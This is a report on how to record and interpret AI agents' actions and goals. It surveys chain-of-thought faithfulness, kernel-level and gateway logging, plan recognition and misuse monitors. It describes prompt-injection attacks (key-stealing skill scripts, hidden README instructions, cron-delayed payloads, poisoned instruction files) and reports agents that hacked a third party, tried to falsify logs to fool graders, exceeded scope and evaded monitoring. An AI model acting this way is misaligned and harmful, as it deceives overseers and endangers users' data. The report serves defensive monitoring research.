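In *Intent as a Security Boundary*, Bhatnagar argues that late instructions are a reason to record an agent's purpose in advance. He separates the purpose a company registers before the agent runs, the purpose stated in its instructions during the run, and the systems it actually touches. Injected text can corrupt the stated purpose, but it can't change the registered one unless the attacker also gets into the register. A mismatch among the three is then a sign that something has redirected the agent. Bhatnagar admits that no product fully does this yet.

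His method would have handled the "GO" message easily, because breaking into another company was not part of the exercise. It would work less well on "find and fix the bug", which is loose enough to cover many redirections. The software also can't treat every later change of plan as a hijacking. An expense agent, for example, should revise its plan after reading the company's expense policy.

Labelling text by source helps distinguish such revisions from hijackings, provided the model follows the labels. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and to treat retrieved documents as information. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of user attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. It resisted 99.79% of instructions planted in third-party content (about one in 480 succeeded), compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol (about one in 27).

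The testing company Gray Swan allowed repeated attempts with a set of 1,810 selected attacks, and estimated that an attacker with 15 tries would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. These figures measure the whole model's resistance, so they don't show how much the labels contribute. A model can also know the source of a message and still respond wrongly. In AISI's simulated exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead when only automated messages came back. In some of those cases, it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

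### Written reasoning that does not match the choice

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers call this text faithful when it is a true account of how the model reached its decision. If it were faithful, an analyst could find the agent's operative aim by reading it.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to show how the model reached its answer. First, the model may settle on an answer and write a justification afterwards. Researchers test for this by checking whether the reasoning mentions something known to have changed the answer. Second, the model may need the extra computation that comes with writing at length, while the words don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning to see whether performance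 suffers. Third, the model may hide its real reasoning in text that reads as something else. Researchers test for this by rewording the text and checking whether performance suffers.

The first test usually involves a planted hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option. The researchers keep only the cases where the model switches to the professor's answer. On the usual scoring, the reasoning is unfaithful if it never mentions the hint.

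The paper, which used three small open models, argues that this scoring is too strict. Suppose the professor's view leads the model to look for arguments for that option, and it writes down the ones it finds. Those arguments may have produced the answer, even though the model never mentions the professor. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can mention a hint that did not influence it.

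*Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on a range of reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their answers to the user. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged it in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and 0.0% of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is far too large to come from a few missed words. An analyst who sees only the final answer therefore misses most of the evidence.

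The overall faithfulness scores are less reliable because they depend a good deal on the grading method. One method in *Lie to Me* rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another rated 82.6%. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

These tests are a poor guide to long tasks because a model could often answer their questions without writing anything down. When a problem has too many steps to solve internally, a model has to write down intermediate results and use them, and a monitor can read them too. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, measured where that need begins by giving models more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, without letting them reason in writing, and comparing the results with the time people need. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes.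 That limit had doubled about once a year, and their median forecast was that it would reach 25 minutes by 2030.

The forecast may already be out of date. According to OpenAI, AISI's evaluations suggest that the limit may have risen about tenfold with Astra, which would take it from GPT-5.5's three minutes to about half an hour. An agent can do a lot of harm in steps that would each take a person less time than that.

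For hard tasks, the reasoning has still been very informative. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking a third party and that this was probably unauthorised. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read this reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but monitors weren't running on those tests. OpenAI had also used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitoring of this sort of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of incident.

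Wijk and colleagues found that many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions to fool the software they thought would grade them. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. The two investigations still emphasize different motives. OpenAI says a primary motive for the attack was to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many already had the answers and believed the grader would reject them. The agents' reasoning leaves little doubt that they were trying to cheat, but there is still room for disagreement about how.

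An agent may still exceed a limit that its reasoning shows it is aware of. In a subset of AISI's runs chosen as likely to tempt Astra, it considered the scope of its exercise every time and often went outside it anyway. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its choices.

Written reasoning may become less useful as models gain more control over it. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when they knew someone was monitoring them. Astra is much better at this, and it sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly confined to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. The trend also varies by company.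 *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports a slight increase in control for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and none for Google's Gemini 4 Argon after Google adjusted for the length of the reasoning.

How much an analyst loses without the reasoning depends on the behaviour. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions would reveal an agent's misbehaviour even to a monitor that couldn't read its reasoning. Deliberately poor work is harder to identify without the reasoning because it can look just like an honest failure.

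## How are an agent's actions recorded and linked to its instructions?

An agent's action passes through several pieces of software before it takes effect, and four of them can record it: the framework that runs the agent, a gateway in front of its model and tools, the operating system, and the service that receives the call. Each record leaves out something that another contains, so an investigator usually has to match entries from more than one to find out which instruction led to which effect.

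### Where software can record an action

The framework that runs the agent's loop can log the prompt, the model's response, each tool call and each result, in order. But developers have to add recording code to every component they want to cover, and if a tool starts another program, the log normally doesn't record what that program does. The agent may also be able to edit the log, and many agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to falsify theirs. An editable log is therefore weak evidence unless cryptography makes the edits detectable.

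A gateway is a server that an agent's requests pass through on their way to a model or a tool. A company can use one gateway to record the traffic of many agents without changing each agent's code. Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, acknowledges in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that gateways don't provide a complete trace. Planning inside the application, work by local tools and calls that bypass the gateway never reach it.

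The operating system provides a lower-level record. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. A log of system calls therefore covers every program the agent starts, even one it has just written. The log would show Ruth's agent opening the hotel invoice and connecting to the expense system, but not the amounts it entered, because those would normally leave the machine encrypted.

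The expense system's own log would show both lines, $190 and $70, with the time they were submitted and the account used. This is the best evidence of what the agent changed in that system, but it doesn't cover what the agent did elsewhere. If the agent signs in as Ruth, the log may record the claim as hers.

### The fields of one record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a tool call. For the second line on Ruth's expense form, they might look like this:

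| Field | Example value | When to record it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Always |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `add_expense_line` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_0172` | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` | Recommended if available |
| `error.type` | (absent, as the call succeeded) | After an error |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | "conference facilities", $70 | Only if the developer opts in |
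| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | "accepted" | Only if the developer opts in |

The finance department would mostly care about the last two rows, which are off by default because they may contain sensitive information. Without them, the log would show two successful calls to the expense form, with no amounts or descriptions.

A separate span describes the agent's whole run. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, it can hold the agent's name and version, the model, and a number identifying the conversation. Spans for model calls and tool calls are nested under it and share one trace number. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting the two. The tool's server can record its own span, but Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that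 this span joins the agent's trace only if both sides pass the trace number along. Otherwise the company has two disconnected traces of the same call.

Nested spans show the order of events but not which text led to a call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording where each argument came from and which later steps used the result. For Ruth, these details could show whether the phrase "conference facilities" came from the invoice or first appeared in the model's response. A sample record in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) adds the agent's plan, the permission it used, and the version of the policy that authorised the call. An investigator could then check which calls used a particular permission after the plan changed.

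These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry began work on them in April 2024, originally for calls to models, and later added agents and MCP. In June 2026 it moved them to their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang. Some products use them anyway. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, notes that Claude Code can already produce many of the fields. However, OpenTelemetry tells developers of older recording software to keep the old format as the default, so two companies that both use OpenTelemetry can still have logs in different formats.

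### Why one logged call can have many effects

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that a framework log would miss almost entirely. An agent was checking a bibliography for fabricated entries using a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. An attacker had added an instruction to the skill to refresh a cache by running a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The script uploaded the user's private SSH keys, which can give access to other computers, and then ran the citation check as expected.

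The framework's log recorded one command that finished without an error. The system calls showed that the script started `curl`, a data-transfer program, which opened a private key and connected to an outside server. The framework had worked normally, but it only starts a script and waits for the output. The script and any programs it starts make their own system calls to the kernel.

Harmless runs have the same gap, and a logged call can suggest either less activity than took place or more. In one run, the agent wrote a short piece of code to look up seven titles in an online database. The framework counted this as one action, but the code made 35 connections. Later in that run, the agent launched a script to search Google Scholar. The script lacked a component it needed, and the system calls showed that it never contacted any server.

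System calls don't include the reason for an action, because the kernel doesn't need one to open a file. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that enforces written rules using only system calls. On one benchmark, the monitor caught all 199 attacks and flagged 5 of 218 harmless runs. But an agent may run a text search over a folder that happens to contain a file of passwords. The monitor can't distinguish this from a deliberate attempt to read the passwords, so it treats the agent as having read them and blocks what the agent does next.

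The same problem arises with network connections. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without authorisation. The agent already had the right data and uploaded it to get a web address that its browser tool could cite, but in a network log the upload would look like theft.

In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) recorded the same workload with an application log, Langfuse, and a kernel monitor, also called Agent-Warden. An agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. The Langfuse log included the prompts and model calls but did not track the data once it was in the file. Agent-Warden traced the file to the program that read it but recorded no prompts. It rebuilt the full chain in all 30 runs on each of four setups. Every run used the same scripted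 workload, so the results show that the monitor is consistent, but not how it would handle other activity.

### How AgentSight links the two records

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records an agent's system calls alongside its exchange with its model and tries to match the two. The system uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The kernel checks that these programs are safe before running them.

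Agents usually exchange text with their models over an encrypted connection. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions that encrypt and decrypt this traffic, so it can copy each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption without changing the agent's code. Other eBPF programs record when processes start, open files or connect to the network. A filter in the kernel limits the volume by keeping only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

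AgentSight then uses three signals to decide which response led to which action:

- **Process ancestry.** AgentSight builds a family tree of processes. If the agent starts a shell, the shell starts a script and the script starts `curl`, the tree connects `curl` to the agent.
- **Timing.** It associates a response with actions that follow closely, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments.** It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the response in the system calls that follow.

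Suppose a model's response contains a command to open `invoice.pdf`, and a child process opens that file 80 milliseconds later. Process ancestry, matching arguments and timing all link the action to the response. The link is weaker for a script such as `sync_cache.sh` that steals private keys and uploads them. The response would name the script but probably not the keys, so matching arguments would link the response to the start of the script but not to the theft. If the script ran for several seconds before the upload, the upload would also fall outside the time window, and only ancestry would link it to the response.

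Once AgentSight has linked the events, it puts them in a log and passes them to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on an agent assigned to download and build a C program. The program's README directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions to send `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts, to an outside server. The instructions described this as a necessary part of the build. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the agent fetching the page to the file leaving the machine, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the run a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

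This is a case study of one attack that the system caught. Zheng and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate or check how many of the links were correct. Their other two cases concern efficiency. In one, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and in the other, six coding agents working as a team sometimes delayed each other by locking files. The second model may also be vulnerable to the attack it is meant to detect, since Bühler and colleagues warn that hostile text in tool results can mislead a model acting as judge.

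### When the action comes an hour later

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that AgentSight would fail to link to the agent's instructions. An attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it with cron, the Linux job scheduler. An hour later, cron starts the script, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine. Cron isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards these events. Even without the filter, the hour's delay would put them far outside the time window.

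The AgentLoupe system gives each new prompt a number and attaches it to the process handling the prompt. When the process writes a file, the file gets the number too, and so does any process that later opens the file. In the cron attack, the number passes from the prompt to the script and from the script to the process that cron starts.

The same method worked across sessions. In one session, an agent wrote a harmful command into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions. In a later session, an agent read the file and ran the command in response to an ordinary request. An investigator could not have told from the later user's message where the command came from, but the number on the file identified the earlier session.

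Labels can also spread too far. If an agent edits a file that many programs read, all of those programs could appear to be acting on the agent's prompt. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each new prompt its own number and separately recording its connection to the previous prompt. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often their labels are wrong or missing, so their evidence, too, consists of case studies.

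Tracking of this kind slows agents only slightly. Zheng and colleagues ran three tasks three times each with and without AgentSight, and Bao and colleagues ran similar tasks five times each:

| Task | Slowdown from AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | Slowdown from AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | Slowdown from AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
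| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The overhead of less than 3% that Zheng and colleagues advertise is an average across three tasks. The highest was 4.9%, or 1.1 extra seconds on a task of about 23 seconds. With so few runs, ordinary variation could account for much of the difference between tasks.

### Larger tests

Bühler and colleagues went beyond case studies by running 50 sessions covering five kinds of attack, half with the malicious instruction and half without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 sessions, and AgentSpy, which applies fixed rules to system calls, caught 14 of them. It raised no alarms in the other 32. That is encouraging, but a detector with a long-run false alarm rate of 9% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 32 sessions.

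All four misses involved the same attack. A script added a hostile server to the project's settings as a place to send code, but the agent didn't send anything there during the test. Changing the settings was within the agent's normal permissions, so it broke none of the rules. The harm would have come later, when somebody used the new setting.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions and compared three kinds of evidence: the application log (the prompt, tool descriptions and transcript), the system calls, and both together. They gave each kind to ten detectors and rated them on the same scale as Fomin's probes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the averages for four of the twelve attack types:

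| Attack | Application log | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoning an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Planting a false reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

When a tool secretly copies credentials, the transcript records neither the read nor the write. An operator with only the application log would therefore do little better than guessing on some attacks that are fairly easy to detect from system calls. Detection from system calls alone was well above chance on all twelve attack types, but it was clearly weaker than detection from the application log on false references, which work entirely through text and produce no distinctive system calls.

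The detectors behind these averages were trained on examples of every attack type. When King and colleagues tested them on types left out of training, seven of the ten still did best with both logs. The highest score of all, 0.922, came from a language model trained on these sessions and using only system calls. Falco, a widely used Linux monitoring tool, scored 0.572 with its default rules. King and colleagues attribute this to Falco's being designed for servers. Activity that would be suspicious on a server, such as starting a shell, can be routine for an agent.

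The study gives good evidence for keeping both logs, but it doesn't test links like AgentSight's. The detectors received a summary of each log for the whole session. King and colleagues describe matching system calls to individual tool calls as a harder open problem. None of these studies measures how often a system connects an action to the right instruction.

### Practical limits

King and colleagues collected about 3,500 events per session, even though they recorded only a short list of system calls. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would store 35 million events. Filtering reduces the volume, but the operator has to decide in advance what to discard. Bühler and colleagues leave out frequent calls that don't name a file, program or server. This loses little, since an earlier entry usually names the file or server involved. AgentSight's filter, however, discards the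 record of the cron attack itself.

Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts and outputs by default. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace, so that the company can restrict who reads the text. A complete log of Ruth's agent would include the receipt for dinner with her sister. Leaving out the text would protect her privacy but also remove the description of the $70 charge.

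A company can install monitors only on machines it controls. If an outside agent uses its website, the company normally has only its own server's log and can't see the agent's prompt or what the agent did elsewhere. Monitoring can also miss agents on the company's own machines. King and colleagues matched events to sessions by running each session in a separate container, an isolated environment on the machine. Their method doesn't cover agents that share a machine without such isolation, agents that were already running when monitoring began, or agents built into code editors and desktop applications.

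Employees may also run agents that nobody approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested software to find them. An early version mistook a harmless program for an agent because the program's settings included a web address for a model. The next version required an actual connection to a model. The tests used artificial agents that were easy to spot, so they provide little evidence of how well the software would find agents that someone is trying to hide.

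Many of these systems also produce their findings too late to prevent harm. King and colleagues score a session only after it has ended, and AgentSight's second model works in the background while the agent continues. An agent can send a file in less time than a model takes to assess the log. Fixed rules are faster because a single forbidden system call can trigger them, and Tether uses such rules to block an agent's next actions. Bühler and colleagues instead let the attack finish inside an isolated virtual machine, so a developer can test a skill before using it on real data.

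Keeping logs doesn't guarantee that an investigation will succeed. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that for most agent systems now in use, nobody can say with confidence afterwards whether the agent complied with policy.

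## What can a record of actions show about an agent's goal?

Even a complete log records only what an agent did, so an investigator still has to infer what it was trying to achieve. Computer scientists and psychologists were studying that problem decades before anyone logged a language model's tool calls. Their methods show what an investigator needs to infer a goal from actions, and some of it has to come from outside the log.

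### Planning in reverse

Plan recognition infers an agent's goal from some of its actions. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) did this with slightly modified planners, which are programs that search for actions that would achieve a given goal. They counted a goal as an explanation if one of the most efficient ways to reach it included the observed actions. If the agent takes a small detour, there may be no goal that meets this test.

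A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, they replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability from Bayes' rule:

**P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)**

The left side is the probability of a goal given the observed actions. The first term on the right is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take those actions. The second term, called the prior, is how likely the goal was before anyone saw the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all the candidate goals must be scaled to add up to 1.

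Ramírez and Geffner calculate the first term from costs. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

**P(actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))**

where β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Suppose a robot moves one square at a time, without diagonals, and may be heading for a spot straight above it, one above and to the left, or one above and to the right. It moves up. For the left and right spots, a sideways first move would have been just as cheap, so Δ is 0 and the probability of the move is 0.5. For the spot straight above, any other first move would have meant two extra steps, so Δ is −2 and, with β at 1, the probability is 0.88. If the three spots were equally likely beforehand, the one straight above now has a probability of 47% and the others 27% each.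 The move is compatible with all three goals, but one of them predicts it better.

One test of the method involved simulated hackers who wanted to break into servers, vandalise them, steal information, or do some combination of these. Given 10% of a hacker's actions, the method always ranked the true goal first, though on average 1.8 of the 15 candidate goals tied for first. Given half the actions, it ranked only the true goal first. However, each of these figures comes from only 15 test problems, and the method was given a full list of the possible goals and actions, which nobody has for an agent with a web browser.

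People seem to reason in a similar way. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a maze and asked which of three marked places it was heading for. When a solid wall stood in the way, a dot that went around it could easily have been heading for one of these places, B. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, the volunteers who saw the same path thought B much less likely, because a dot heading there would have taken the shortcut.

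The mathematical model that best matched their answers allowed the dot to change its goal on the way. A simpler model with a fixed goal could explain a detour only as clumsy movement toward that goal. Similarly, an AI agent that changes course after reading a web page may have acquired a new goal or may be pursuing the old one badly.

### A customer table leaves the company

Suppose a company's reporting agent reads a table of customers, compresses it and uploads the file to an outside address. The security team wants to know whether hidden text in something the agent read had redirected it. Say that 2% of runs involve redirection, that a redirected agent would leave this trace 40% of the time, and that any other run would leave it 1% of the time. Then

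**P(redirected | trace) = (0.02 × 0.4) / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.45**

In 10,000 runs, 200 agents would be redirected, and 80 of them would leave this trace. So would 98 of the 9,800 agents that were not redirected. The team should probably stop the upload and investigate.

Now suppose that the agent's job often includes delivering files to an outside firm, so that 20% of ordinary runs leave the same trace. There are then 1,960 ordinary runs and 80 redirected ones with that trace, and the probability that any one of them was redirected falls to about 0.04. A team that stopped every such upload would block about 25 legitimate deliveries for each theft. The three calls are identical in both cases, and the probability differs only because ordinary runs make those calls more often in this job.

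The prior matters just as much. If attackers redirect only one run in 1,000, the probability that the agent was redirected is about 4%, even at the company where outside deliveries are rare. More detail in the trace can raise the probability. For example, the trace might also show that the agent took the address from a web page it had just read. If a redirected agent is 50 times as likely to do this as one that wasn't redirected, the probability at the company with routine deliveries would rise from 4% to 67%.

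The company can estimate how often ordinary runs leave such a trace by counting old logs. The 40% is harder to estimate because few companies have many records of redirected agents. An anomaly detector avoids this problem by learning what normal traces look like and flagging unusual ones. But an unusual trace is evidence of redirection only if redirected agents are more likely than ordinary ones to produce it, and unusual user requests also lead to unusual traces.

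Even if the team rules out redirection, the agent may still have done something nobody wanted. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes other ways an agent with a well-meaning operator can cause harm. The agent may misinterpret its goal or pursue it too single-mindedly, as when an agent told to reduce cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing customers. The operator may also have set the task up wrongly, as with a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. In the example, the 98 ordinary runs could include an agent with a mistyped address in its settings.

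### Why goals can't be read off behaviour

To calculate how likely an agent with a certain goal is to take a certain action, an investigator has to assume something about the agent's competence. In the robot example, β represented this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an investigator can't derive the assumption from observed behaviour.

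They describe a decision-maker as a reward function R, which specifies what it wants, and a planner p, which turns what it wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, meaning what the decision-maker does in each situation:

**p(R) = π**

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. Everything the reporting agent does therefore fits three different descriptions. The agent may want to upload the table and be good at getting it done. It may want to keep the table private and be so bad at this that it always picks the worst available action. Or it may want nothing and have a fixed response to each situation.

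Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description of an agent doesn't help identify its goal, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce the description in any reasonable programming language. Adding two minus signs, one in front of the goal and one in front of the planner, turns a sensible description into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple. The description with no goals is simpler than the sensible one. More observation doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Replaying a run with one thing changed can therefore distinguish between motives only if the investigator also assumes something about the agent's competence.

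The paper is about inferring what humans want, but its argument doesn't depend on the decision-maker being human. Some guesses about a goal are still better than others. People assume that others are roughly competent, which is enough to rule out the explanation that an agent always picks the worst action for its goal.

A record of actions shows less about an agent's goal when the agent can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one, as current AI agents can. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that looked for real cases of AI systems scheming, had to classify cases in which coding agents deleted files nobody had asked them to delete. Such an agent may be pursuing an objective of its own, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study instructed its classifier to assume an ordinary mistake when in doubt. This keeps weak cases out of the count, but it would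 also exclude an agent whose scheming looked like a mistake.

According to the study, mistakes are likely to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models improve. An investigator can apply the same reasoning to one agent by looking at its other runs. If the reporting agent has told internal and outside addresses apart hundreds of times, it is less likely to have confused them when it sent the customer table to an outside address.

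### Permitted calls that add up to a breach

The reporting agent probably had permission for each of its three calls. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the violations companies care about most depend on the sequence of actions. Reading a database and emailing someone outside the company are each harmless alone, but the first followed by the second may be a leak. Ordinary access control usually decides on each call without considering what the agent did before, so it can't catch a leak by an agent that has permission for both.

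Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that give the probability that an agent's next step would violate a policy. Each rule takes into account which agent is acting, what it has done so far, the step it proposes to take next, and the state of the organisation. The state of the organisation matters because a sequence of actions can involve more than one agent. In a bank that keeps its advisers and traders apart, an advisory agent might read about a pending deal and then delegate a task to a trading agent. Each agent keeps to its own permissions, but together they may pass information about the deal from the advisers to the traders. Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework but no experiments, so their work does not show how well such rules perform in practice.

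A sequence of actions can also change data before it leaves the system. *AgenticOS* gives the example of an agent that reads from an internal service, has a model summarise the result and writes a report. The report may contain secrets without sharing a sentence with the source, so a filter that looks for copied text would miss the leak. *AgenticOS* proposes labelling data by its source and checking the labels when anything leaves the system.

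*Article 14 at runtime*, a forum post about the EU's rules on human oversight of AI, has a similar example of an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. One commenter replied that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. For many agents, removing a permission is a good solution and takes less work than watching how the agent uses it. But a reporting agent needs to read data and deliver reports, so somebody still has to judge its sequence of actions.

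### How well models judge traces

Can language models do what Ramírez and Geffner's planners did? Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave models the rules of a small artificial world, a list of candidate goals and part of an agent's action sequence. The four worlds included stacking blocks and delivering packages. For comparison, they used a conventional program that counts landmarks, which are actions that any agent with a certain goal must take sooner or later. The table gives the share of problems in which the true goal was among those ranked most likely:

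| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B led at the start partly because it named almost five goals per problem, while landmark counting named 1.3. GPT-4o's result is more worrying. It did no better with the whole sequence than with a tenth of it, which suggests that it was relying on the goals that agents in such worlds usually have. A judge like that would reach much the same verdict on the reporting agent whatever the agent did. GPT-4o is old, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.4, but an operator can run the same check on any judge by giving it more of the trace and seeing whether its answers improve.

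Real action records don't list the agent's goals, so most benchmarks cover only whether the agent did something harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes about 6,200 artificial conversations. In some of them, an agent carries out a harmful request that the user has split into parts, or obeys an injected instruction. Two of the monitors tested used the same model and read the same conversation, but one rated the intent behind the tasks taken together and the other rated only the agent's latest action. On split requests, they scored 0.96 and 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On injections, the monitor that rated intent scored 0.52 and the one that rated actions scored 0.985.

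The gap arose because the harmless conversations in the injection test contained the same injected text as the harmful ones. The agent had ignored that text in the harmless conversations, so only its response showed whether the attack had worked.

The monitors were much worse at recognising when the harm began. In one split request, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives credit only if the first alarm comes between the commitment and the final act, here messages 25 to 68. With false alarms limited to 10%, the best monitor met this standard in only half of the split requests, mostly because alarms came too early. Most monitors that rated actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first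 harmful step, apparently because they were still reacting to how dangerous the conversation sounded.

Running a language model on every action is expensive, so *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses rules to choose which actions the model examines. Some rules apply to single actions and others to sequences, such as sensitive data entering the agent's prompt and something later leaving the system. In tests on recorded runs of agents doing office work, the model caught 81.5% of the harmful runs and flagged 11.8% of the harmless ones when it examined every action. After the same model refined the rules and its own instructions for judging, the rule-based system caught 72.8% of the harmful runs and flagged 5.9% of the harmless ones, with fewer than a third as many checks.

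If 2% of runs are harmful, as in the reporting example, a run that the selective system flags would have about a 20% chance of being harmful, compared with 12% for a run flagged by the system that checks everything. Both figures would probably be lower in real use, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs on which two earlier graders had agreed, which removes many of the hard cases. On a separate set of runs, the selective system flagged 24.2% of the harmless ones.

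The judge was a Claude model whose safety guardrails sometimes rejected a request to examine a trace. Zhang and colleagues counted each rejection as an alarm, and 14 of the selective system's 59 detections came only from these rejections. One rejected request involved a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and the judge answered once that word was removed.

Anomaly detectors also have impressive scores, but these can reveal little about false alarms. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a small model trained on agent traces, found 86% and 92% of the anomalies in two outside collections. Both consisted mostly of anomalies, so there were few normal traces on which to raise false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Two standard anomaly detection methods failed on the paper's main test. *TrajAD* (2026) likewise found that general-purpose language models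 struggled to recognise anomalous traces and that a model trained for the job did better.

Judges of this kind are already in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that since August 2026, on most paid plans, the company's coding agent has by default sent each tool call through a classifier instead of asking the user for permission. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

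Auto mode had a much higher miss rate in a harder test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of code, in which the researchers varied how precisely the instructions identified the target. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 19.8% of the others. This is a second-hand account, and another Claude model did most of the labelling. Still, vague instructions should raise the miss rate, because a judge can't easily tell that an agent has deleted the wrong branch if the user never made clear which was the right one.

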